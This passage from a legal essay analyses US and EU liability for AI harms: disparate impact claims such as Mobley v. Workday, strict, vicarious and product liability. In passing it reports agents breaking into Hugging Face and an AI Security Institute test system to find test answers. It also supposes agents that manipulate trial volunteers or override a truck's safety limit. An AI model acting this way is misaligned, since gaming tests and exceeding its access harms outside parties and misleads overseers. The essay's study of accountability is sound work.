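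Upstart, an online lender, let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model in a project that ended in 2024. The two disagreed about how much accuracy a less discriminatory model could lose and still be an acceptable alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), conclude that no purely numerical definition is adequate and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness. That seems right, and it means a developer can't be sure in advance that it has searched enough for a less discriminatory model.

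The search itself carries legal risk. Since 1991 Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting test scores or using different cutoffs by race or sex, so any alternative must apply the same formula to every applicant. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that New Haven discriminated when it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better, without a strong basis for thinking it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. Under *Ricci*, employers may still consider, before giving a test, how to design one that is fair to everyone. Comparing models before release looks much more like designing a test than discarding its results, but replacing a model after it has ranked people is riskier.

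### *Mobley v. Workday*

The most important American test of these rules for AI is a suit that Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, whose software many large employers use to handle applications. Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system and got none of them. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

Workday replied that it doesn't hire anyone for its customers. But Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent because employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates, which they traditionally do themselves. The maker of a spreadsheet that merely applies an employer's own criteria would not be an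 agent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces these laws, filed a brief supporting Mobley. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the agency later deleted the AI guidance it had cited.

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which let people over 40 opt in. Workday had objected that its tools could work differently for different customers. But she found an alleged "unified policy" in the use of Workday's recommendation system itself, as Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains. The common injury was losing the chance "to compete on equal footing with other candidates." This partly solves the problem of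 the applicant who can't prove that she would have got a job, because the injury is being ranked unfairly. But the standard at this stage is lenient, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out, and the court applies a stricter one after the parties have exchanged evidence.

More than 15,000 people joined. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and to refuse to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability claims. The company's arguments, set out in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), all concern the first step of the test:

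- It says there is no single practice. Two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them.
- It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined. In the claimants' declarations, 112 of the employers had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not, and the applicants reported rejection or silence from both.
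- It says there is no proof of disparity. The data contain no ages, so the claimants' expert did not analyze age, and the expert gave no opinion on causation.

Comparing employers is a good idea, since those that left the features off are a natural control group. But the comparison proves little as Workday presents it, because most job applications fail, and a list of rejections will look much the same whether or not a tool has made them more likely. Rejection rates by age in each group would help, but calculating them requires the missing ages. An expert might estimate the ages from graduation dates, but that would invite the same objection as guessing race from surnames.

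Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has decided whether Workday's tools disadvantage anyone, and the company says they assess only qualifications. The age claim also has weak points that Title VII claims don't. An employer can defend against it by showing a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing business necessity. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have also held that the age law's impact rule protects employees but not outside applicants. Those decisions don't bind a court in California.

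### The federal withdrawal

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025). The order made eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" federal policy and directed every agency to give such cases low priority. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so its effect depends on who besides federal agencies can sue.

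The effect is greatest under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programs receiving federal money, such as hospitals and schools. Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and the ban on unequal effects came from agencies' regulations. The Department of Justice (2025) removed that ban from its regulations on December 10, 2025. The Department of Transportation followed on June 10, 2026, and the Department of Labor on July 1, according to HR Law Watch. National Law Review's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI* (2026) explains that private parties can't sue to enforce such regulations, because of the Supreme Court's ruling in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001). If a hospital's triage software now serves one racial group worse by accident, a patient has little recourse under those rules.

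The law on lending is less settled. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule, which took effect in July, states that the act doesn't authorize disparate impact claims. Lenders will face discrimination claims from the bureau only where something like an email shows intentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). A credit model is unlikely to produce that kind of evidence. In August the FTC adopted the same view of the act in a 2–0 vote, and it also stopped enforcing parts of three settlements with car dealers. The FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, said in 2024 that every court to consider the question had accepted disparate impact claims under the act, according to American Banker's *FTC,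 like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Courts no longer defer to agencies on what a statute means, so the rule may not survive a private suit.

The government has given up less than it seems on AI in employment. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that before the order, the EEOC had never brought its own suit over an employer's use of AI. But private claimants have lost a well-funded ally with the power to demand records.

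### Is the doctrine constitutional?

On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's approach violates the Constitution. It reasoned that government may not discriminate by race, or pressure private parties to do so, without an exceptionally strong reason. Because nearly every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, it argued, an employer who might have to justify every disparity has a reason to hire by race until the disparities disappear. In its view, New Haven faced that pressure. Justice Antonin Scalia had predicted in *Ricci* that the Court would have to resolve the conflict between disparate-impact liability and equal protection.

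The office would save Title VII by reading it narrowly. Employment practices would be presumed to be job-related, and an employer would need only a rational business purpose. Claimants would have to meet a strict standard of causation and identify an alternative that is just as effective. The employer would get the benefit of any reasonable doubt about the alternative's cost. The doctrine would then serve only to expose practices that probably hide intentional discrimination. The office takes this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act to require a strong inference of intent.

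That reading would make disparate-impact liability almost useless for AI. Any model trained to predict job performance has a plausible business purpose, and the lender in the example above could reject the 81.9% version by pointing to its 100 extra mistakes. Nobody intended the disparity in either case. Critics of the withdrawal think the doctrine matters more as AI spreads because, as Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* puts it, "most algorithmic models are not designed to be discriminatory."

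The narrow reading fits the statute badly. Congress stated in the 1991 act that it meant to restore the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. A test that any rational purpose satisfies is weaker than the one in *Wards Cove*. In *Griggs*, the Court imposed liability even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office answers that the facts of *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of intent. It has a point about the history, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, but the Court did not rely on that.

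The argument about incentives is harder to dismiss. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court took it seriously but limited the doctrine rather than abandoning it. The Court accepted that a public body may be aware of race when it chooses race-neutral ways to widen opportunity. A search for a less discriminatory model can qualify, since the finished model scores everyone the same way. But it is also an unusually explicit case of choosing something for its racial results, and the office argues that even a neutral measure is discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. Courts haven't settled whether that argument applies to a developer who picks the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. One supporter of the opinion, writing at The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), expects the EEOC to sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact suits, and such a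 case would raise that question directly.

The opinion, which is not a court ruling, binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It also leaves out age discrimination, because the Constitution doesn't treat age like race. Its reasoning therefore doesn't apply to Mobley's certified age claim.

### What the states have kept

Title VII's three-step test remains in force, and private claimants can still use it. American Banker reports that California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have also written disparate impact into state law. Those laws protect claims in these states if the federal doctrine fails.

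California's rules on automated decision systems in employment took effect on October 1, 2025. They confirm that the state's discrimination law covers such systems, require employers to keep the related data for four years, and make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defense. Their definition of an agent includes a firm that uses software to perform a function traditionally performed by employers, which is close to Mobley's theory. New Jersey adopted general disparate impact rules in December 2025. These cover employment, housing and lending, and apply to automated tools.

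Colorado's 2024 AI law would have gone further by requiring developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that relies mainly on notices and explanations to the people affected. The new law is due to take effect in January 2027. It is useful for rejected applicants to learn that software was involved, but one applicant's explanation can't show whether results differ between groups.

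New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit and publish the ratios between groups' selection rates, but the law sets no minimum ratio. A state audit in December 2025 criticized the city's enforcement. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim.

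State discrimination law may apply beyond a state's borders. On June 22, 2026, Lin held that California's law can cover Workday's screening of people outside California for jobs in other states, because the company allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software used gaps in employment as a proxy for disability. If higher courts agree, California's rules would apply to much of the country's hiring software, since many of the companies that make it are based there. The executive order directs the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state disparate impact rules, though the FTC says its own statement does not override them.

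### Disparities that no single defendant caused

All of these rules apply to one defendant's practice at a time. Suppose five employers, each with a different set of applicants, select 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each passes the four-fifths rule, and none has a statistically significant gap. Together they selected 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a difference of more than three standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about 0.15% of the time, but a court would still ask which employer's practice caused it.

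The disparity grows if the same people apply to all five employers. Even if the employers decide independently, all five will reject about 1% of the men and 3% of the women. Women are then three times as likely to be rejected everywhere, although each employer's ratio of 0.83 looks lawful. If the employers used the single shared tool from the earlier example, all five would reject 40% of the men and 50% of the women.

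When employers share a tool, claimants at least have a single vendor to sue. If Mobley wins on agency, they could treat the vendor's model as one practice and measure its effects across every employer that uses it, which would also give them enough applicants to rule out chance. This would work only if the vendor kept the right records and its customers hadn't configured the tool into many different practices. If the five employers bought from five vendors whose models happen to make the same mistakes, agency doesn't help, because each vendor is responsible only for its own small gap.

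People whom every tool rejects may have no claim under this doctrine, however arbitrary the reason for their rejection, unless they belong disproportionately to a group that the law protects.

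## Strict liability for dangerous activities and for an agent's acts

Disparate impact law compares groups of people, so it can't help a business whose servers are wrecked by a runaway agent, or the family of a patient who dies because an agent shut off a hospital's power. They could sue for negligence, but they would lose if the company behind the agent had taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, that company would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. Judges have long imposed strict liability on people who engage in unusually dangerous activities and on employers whose employees injure someone. Several legal scholars want to extend one of these two rules to AI.

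### From a burst reservoir to the Restatements

The rule on dangerous activities began with a flood in Lancashire in 1860. A mill owner, John Rylands, had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they found disused mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, water burst down the shafts and flooded a coal mine that Thomas Fletcher was working nearby. Rylands had not been careless himself, since he knew nothing about the shafts and had left the work to people who seemed competent. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held him liable anyway. It ruled that someone who brings onto their land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril," at least if that use of the land is out of the ordinary.

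English judges have narrowed the rule in Rylands v Fletcher in ways that make it hard to apply to AI agents that escape from a sandbox. In 1946 the House of Lords rejected a claim by an inspector who was injured when a shell exploded inside a munitions factory, because nothing had escaped from the premises. In 2003 it confined the rule to damage to interests in land, so the rule doesn't cover the copying of a dataset.

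American courts developed a broader doctrine of abnormally dangerous (or "ultrahazardous") activities, and blasting with dynamite is the standard example. They often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Second Restatement (1977) tells judges to weigh six factors, which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies to AI:

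1. The activity creates a high risk of some harm to people, land or belongings.
2. The harm is likely to be great.
3. Reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.
4. The activity is not in common usage.
5. The place is unsuitable for it.
6. Its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The Third Restatement (2010) replaced this list with two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Under either version, the defendant is strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If a truck loaded with dynamite runs over a pedestrian and nothing explodes, the pedestrian has to prove negligence.

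### Would running a frontier model qualify?

Most training and test runs of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, hurt nobody, but the same is true of most blasting. Evidence is accumulating that these runs carry a high risk of some harm. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, cites a report from Britain's AI Security Institute that a model tried to break into the institute's own testing systems to find answers to an impossible test. Both incidents happened while agents were running, so a judge might well classify running a capable agent separately from training the model behind it.

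To show that the harm could be severe, a claimant could cite a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But that statement is a forecast, whereas the judges who made the rules for reservoirs and dynamite had seen the damage these caused. The break-in at Hugging Face, by agents looking for test answers, was not harm on the scale the statement describes.

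The third factor is the claimant's best. No developer knows how to guarantee that a frontier model will behave as intended. Porcaro calls the OpenAI breach "a perfect example," but I'd put it the other way: it is a poor example, because

OpenAI ran the tests without its monitors, and ordinary care might have prevented the breach or ended it sooner. The case for strict liability would be much stronger if an agent escaped despite full monitoring.

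Under the Third Restatement, common usage defeats the claim by itself, so it could decide the matter. Only a few companies train frontier models, which helps the claimant. But the Restatement's commentary treats gas mains and electric lines as common even where one company runs them all, because they are everywhere in the community. A developer would argue that its models are common for the same reason. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), expects claimants to have more difficulty with this factor as more developers build models with dangerous abilities.

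The suitability of the place matters for blasting in a city, but an AI agent can reach servers anywhere, regardless of where its data center is. Henson would drop this factor and the one on common usage. The factor on value to the community favors the developer if the judge considers all of AI's uses, but the claimant if the judge considers only one risky test. *Just Strict Liability*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, criticizes this kind of choice, warning that judges who decide on policy grounds which dangers count as extraordinary can give an activity they favor an economic subsidy by classifying it as ordinary. AI is an obvious candidate for such a subsidy.

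Traditionally, the doctrine also covers only physical harm (injury and property damage), and Porcaro concedes that extending it to data theft or financial loss would be new. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. They reason that the danger of a gun comes from its improper use, not its sale. A developer that releases a model could rely on that distinction, but OpenAI couldn't have in July because it was running the agents itself.

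A claim over the Hugging Face break-in would probably fail for lack of physical harm. If a monitored hacking test escaped its controls and killed hospital patients, a claimant would have a fair chance of winning in a state that follows the Second Restatement and a worse chance in a state that follows the Third.

### Care and the number of runs

In a negligence case, the court usually considers how carefully the defendant did something, and seldom whether they did it too often. The economist Steven Shavell used this to argue for strict liability. Ramakrishnan illustrates the point with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few if any judges would let a jury call the driver negligent for driving them. If he had to pay for every accident, he would take the longer route only when the view was worth more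 to him than the added risk to others.

Strict liability can prevent a test run that negligence would allow. Suppose one more run of a hacking test is worth $4 million to its operator. Due care costs $2 million and cuts the expected harm to outsiders from $10 million to $5 million, and no known precaution removes the rest. A court applying negligence would require the precautions, because they prevent $5 million of harm for $2 million. An operator that takes them owes nothing if the run goes wrong, so it expects to gain $2 million (4 − 2) and goes ahead, although society as a whole expects to lose $3 million (4 − 2 − 5 = −3). Under strict liability, the operator would also expect to pay for the remaining $5 million of harm, so it would cancel the run.

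The operator takes the same precautions under both rules but does fewer runs under strict liability. If four possible runs were worth $12 million, $9 million, $4 million and $3 million, a careful operator would do all four under negligence. Their total value of $28 million would equal the $8 million cost of care plus $20 million of expected harm, leaving society no better off. Under strict liability, the operator would do only the first two, for a net gain of $7 million.

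A judge could in theory reach the same result by ruling that the last two runs were unreasonable. But the judge would need to know what each run was worth to the operator, who has an incentive to exaggerate. Strict liability leaves that estimate to the operator, who loses money by getting it wrong. Strict liability works only if the operator can estimate the harm and would have to pay for it.

### Four proposals

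Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has made the most developed case for applying strict liability to AI. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) that best practices may not be good enough when nobody has solved the underlying safety problems, and that a developer should sometimes wait instead of releasing a model with the best safeguards available. Strict liability gives the developer a financial reason to wait.

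Some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay, and after the worst of them there might be no working courts. Weil would therefore add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, in cases that look like near misses. His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial, struggles to find volunteers honestly, and manipulates people into joining. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a similar system might have deceived its overseers on a much larger scale.

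The method works only if near misses are common enough. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could add $1 billion to each judgment and the developer would face the whole expected cost. If there were only ten, courts would have to add $100 billion to each judgment, which the developer couldn't pay. Weil acknowledges this limit. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that companies might eliminate the near misses without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. He proposes basing the award heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated, so that a company saves most by reducing both.

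American law makes such awards difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, so a $5 million injury would usually support less than $50 million in punitive damages. Courts can sometimes count the harm that the conduct might have caused, but a judge would have to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that never happened, and experts disagree enormously about how likely one is.

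Henson argues for strict liability because it is hard for victims to show what care developers owed if the developers can't foresee what their systems will do. She would pair it with insurance modeled on the nuclear industry's, including a cap on what companies pay. Weil rejects such a cap because it would weaken the incentive to prevent the largest harms.

Henson's main example, though, is software that selects patients for extra care and favored white patients over Black ones. It is an odd fit for strict liability. A developer can measure that disparity and retrain the model, so the case looks much more like a disparate impact problem than like blasting. Henson herself limits strict liability to injuries to people, land and personal property, and to uses of AI that could count as abnormally dangerous.

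Eight days after OpenAI announced its involvement in the break-in, Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, proposed making the company that hosts a model and the person or firm that uses it jointly and severally liable. Judges and juries would no longer have to work out from cutting-edge research what reasonable care required. This could be hard on a small business whose agent does something no user could have predicted, but the victim could at least sue the host, which probably kept records.

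The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from July 2026, puts the liability almost exactly where Porcaro doesn't. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and it wrote the bill for state legislatures. The bill declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous and makes their developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

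- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, in one event or over 12 months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion of property damage over 12 months.

The bill defines a frontier developer as one that controls a model capable of harm on that scale and has conducted a training run using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That figure is in brackets so that each state can set its own. The model must also be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, so specialized systems are exempt. Any frontier developer that helped create the model, including by fine-tuning another developer's model, could have to pay for the whole loss and then recover shares from the others. The bill exempts independent deployers, cloud providers, users and universities, but they could still be liable under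 other laws.

A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design, and it couldn't use a contract to pass the cost to its customers. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those involving modified copies.

The thresholds exclude ordinary accidents from the bill, but the cutoff is abrupt. A developer whose model kills 99 people would still face the old rules. The Hugging Face break-in almost certainly falls below the thresholds, and so does any pattern of unfair rejections. The bill also treats interaction harm unevenly. Developers share liability when they worked on the same model or its predecessors, but the bill doesn't specify how to treat two unrelated models that black out a city together. If two companies'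 models each cause 60 deaths in separate accidents, neither company meets the 100-death threshold.

### The case for keeping negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers don't collect all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm would stop some useful work. Suppose the $4 million test run also finds software flaws whose repair is worth $6 million to other companies. Society now gains $3 million from the run, but a strictly liable operator still expects to lose $3 million and cancels it.

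Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, agrees and suggests grants, tax credits or prizes. A $6 million subsidy would rescue this run. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy doesn't change how a model answers a particular question. If a developer must pay whenever someone misuses information about safe doses of a medicine, it will train the model to refuse such questions too often, however much public money it receives. A subsidy would have to reward the useful answers themselves, and it is hard to imagine a legislature designing one. This objection is strong for chatbots with millions of users but weaker for internal tests, where the company makes a few large decisions and a government could subsidize the valuable ones.

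Ramakrishnan also thinks strict liability for misuse would reach absurdly far. If a model teaches programming well enough for a beginner to steal from a crypto wallet, a general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay. Limiting the rule to abnormally dangerous abilities avoids that result, but it requires a line between, for example, carrying out a cyberattack and finding flaws in code. He sees no way to draw that line except by weighing risks against reasons for release, which courts already do in negligence cases.

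On Shavell's point about activity levels, Weil argues in a July 2026 manuscript that negligence law can't cover dangerous AI behavior that current science can't predict or prevent, because no reasonable precaution was available. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a model that might behave this way can itself be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball that hit a passerby, Lord Reid said that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, it shouldn't be played there at all.

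That seems right about the decision to release a plainly dangerous model. It is less convincing about the fourth test run in the earlier example, because a jury would have to distinguish that run from the second by its value to the company.

Strict liability would also spare the claimant from proving that OpenAI's monitors would have prevented the harm. Weil considers such proof a serious obstacle with systems as opaque as AI models. The claimant would need to show only that the dangerous activity caused the harm.

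Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove with a malfunction doctrine. It builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), under which a jury may infer carelessness from an accident of a kind that usually results from it. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong for a person, or violates a clear expectation of safety, the claimant could go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. Casey (2020) had argued similarly in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that the detailed logs kept by modern machines often let courts infer who was at fault without replacing the ordinary rules. Either version of the malfunction doctrine would help when a single agent commits an obvious wrong, but would do little for interaction harm, because there may be no malfunction to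 point to.

Ramakrishnan also wants judges to fill another gap in negligence law, which generally gives no remedy for purely financial loss between strangers. In one of his examples, which is close to the Hugging Face case, a model repeatedly enters someone's database and damages nothing, but forces the owner to spend heavily on investigating and protecting it. Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, currently offers the owner no redress. He would impose a duty on developers to take care that their agents don't do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if people did them.

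His most troubling point is that every kind of liability gives a company a reason not to test for dangers, because testing creates evidence that it knew about a danger and perhaps that its model caused a particular injury. Strict liability adds to this incentive to avoid evidence in one way. If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody may be able to prove which model a hacker used, whereas a hosted service keeps logs. In a negligence case, choosing the riskier release would at least count against the developer.

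Strict liability reduces the incentive to hide carelessness, since carelessness no longer decides who pays. But carelessness can still bring punitive damages, and under Weil's plan companies would have more to lose, because documenting a near miss would create evidence for an enormous award against them. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but he concludes that liability can't solve the problem and that the law must require developers to investigate risks before anyone is hurt.

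*Rethinking Robot Liability* (Henderson 2026, Boston College Law Review) opposes strict liability for AI as a category. An AI treadmill and an AI demolition robot don't carry the same risk, and courts have long used negligence and product liability to deal with new technologies. Henderson also argues that no theory of tort law can justify a separate system for harms from AI. If a human and a program make the same mistake with the same result, it is hard to explain why only the human's victim should have to prove fault.

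These are good arguments against a rule for all AI, but most of the proposals above are narrower. The law already treats dynamite differently from a pickaxe, even when they cause the same damage. Henderson accepts that specific legislation is the right approach where an AI activity could be catastrophic, and the model bill is roughly that kind of legislation.

### When an employer answers for an employee

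Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the delivery company even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver perfectly. The claimant must still prove that the driver was careless, so the liability is strict only for the employer. The driver must also have been acting within the scope of the job, which excludes an independent course of conduct not intended to serve the employer. A business usually isn't liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, who decides how to do the work.

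Some scholars would treat an AI agent as an employee and its user or developer as the employer. This would cover wrongs that negligence misses, which Ramakrishnan concedes is a real advantage. If a company's AI sales agent defrauded a customer, the company would have to pay for the fraud whether or not it had a duty to prevent financial loss.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to finish tests OpenAI had set, so a court could plausibly find that they were doing their job, though very badly. That finding would be harder to reach for an agent that was sent to buy party supplies and defrauded a stranger in an unrelated conversation. A model that someone has downloaded and runs independently doesn't act for its developer.

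Proving that an agent was careless is also difficult. A court could compare its error rate with that of human professionals, but if nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, the model's own mistakes become the standard for judging it. If an agent that manages a whole house burns it down, the court may have no group to compare it with.

Dividing work among agents can reduce a company's exposure to liability. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user tells one model things that suggest she is suicidal. A week later she asks a different model from the same company about tall buildings nearby, and it answers. The second model's answer wasn't careless given the information it had, so the developer would be less exposed than if one model had handled both conversations. But the risk to the user was the same, and the developer could have monitored both conversations.

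The comparison with an employer and employee is even harder to apply when the agents belong to different companies. Suppose a retailer's agent asks a logistics firm's agent to speed up a delivery, and that agent asks a trucking company's agent to reroute a truck. The trucking company's agent overrides a safety limit and the truck crashes. An ordinary employer hires, instructs and can dismiss the employee, but here control was split among four companies. The retailer set the goal, the logistics firm chose the trucking company, the trucking company decided what its agent could control, and an AI developer shaped how the agent responds to pressure. The retailer and the logistics firm would each argue that they dealt with an independent contractor. A court would probably hold the trucking company liable because it ran the agent that overrode the limit.

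Vicarious liability can transfer responsibility for an agent's wrong to a company, but it doesn't apply if no agent overrode anything or did anything else wrong. For example, twenty retailers' agents might make reasonable requests for faster delivery, and the rerouted trucks might block the road to a hospital.

The dangerous-activities rule handles contractors better. Rylands had to pay for the flood even though contractors built his reservoir, and American courts generally hold a business liable when it hires a contractor for abnormally dangerous work. If judges or legislators classified some uses of AI agents as abnormally dangerous, a company that commissioned the work couldn't avoid liability by blaming another company's agent farther down the chain. The claimant would still have to prove that the work caused the harm.

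## Product liability: responsibility for defects without fault

Manufacturers are strictly liable for injuries from defective products, so someone injured by a health app may have a claim even though few judges would call running the app abnormally dangerous. How much this rule helps people harmed by AI depends on whether software counts as a product and on what makes it defective.

### What counts as a defect

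In 1944 the Supreme Court of California decided the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress who badly cut her hand when a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in it. She couldn't show what the bottler had done wrong. The majority let the jury infer carelessness from the explosion, but Justice Roger Traynor thought the bottler should pay without any finding of negligence, because it could best reduce the danger and could spread the cost over its customers. The court adopted his view in 1963, and most American states followed. Their courts now recognize three kinds of defect:

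- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, like a flaw in a single bottle.
- A design defect makes every copy of the product unreasonably dangerous.
- A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger that they could have avoided.

A claimant can prove a manufacturing defect just by showing that the item differs from its design. That seldom helps with software, because every copy is the same and a model that gives dangerous advice is usually running as its developer trained it.

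Most AI cases will therefore be about design, where the law is much closer to negligence. Under the risk-utility test, which the Third Restatement adopted for products in 1998, the claimant must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Suppose an app that recommends insulin doses causes 20 serious overdoses a year, each costing $200,000. Checking every dose against a safe maximum would cost $500,000 a year and prevent 15 overdoses, saving $3 million, so the design looks defective without the check. But if the check also blocked some correct high doses and caused 13 equally costly injuries a year, adding it would leave patients and the company together $100,000 a year worse off (3.0 − 0.5 − 2.6 = −0.1, in millions).

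A court in a negligence case would weigh a design's risks and benefits in much the same way. Under product liability, however, the claimant doesn't have to show which people at the company should have known what. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers this focus on the product itself one of the most promising ways to deal with AI harm. California also helps claimants by requiring the manufacturer to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury.

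Under the older consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, argues that people who have been adequately warned don't expect a product to be free of risk, so an injury caused by AI isn't necessarily a malfunction. That is sensible for a diagnostic tool that finds more tumors than doctors do but still misses some, but it also rewards developers for writing longer warnings. American courts sometimes infer a defect from a malfunction alone, and Ramakrishnan would copy that rule into negligence law.

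### Europe's new rules for software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the European Union's 1985 product liability rules. It covers products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and the company that provides an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software.

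Product liability law does not treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The maker of a medical chatbot could argue that the chatbot's answers are information too. A system that calculates an answer for one patient is probably better viewed as software causing damage as it runs, but no court has settled the point.

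An injured person can sue the manufacturer, which includes any company that puts its own brand on the product. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative, or, if neither exists, the company that stored and shipped the product. If none of these can be found in the EU, she can ask the shop, or in some cases the online platform, to name one of them or its own supplier. The shop or platform becomes liable if it fails to do so within a month. A company that substantially modifies a product and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer, so a deployer that retrains a model for a new purpose may take on the developer's liability, but a hospital that only uses a diagnostic tool does not.

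A manufacturer remains responsible after the sale for as long as it can update the software. It must pay for harm from defects caused by its updates, by the system's continued learning, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, but not if the owner fails to install the safety updates it supplies. Claims usually expire ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. If learning substantially changes an AI system, the period starts again.

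Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its ability to learn, and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. According to the preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company whose product can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. But judges still have to decide how safe a dosing app should be, and they will probably compare it with rival apps and with doctors, which would make liability depend partly on reasonableness again.

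### Proving a defect without the maker's records

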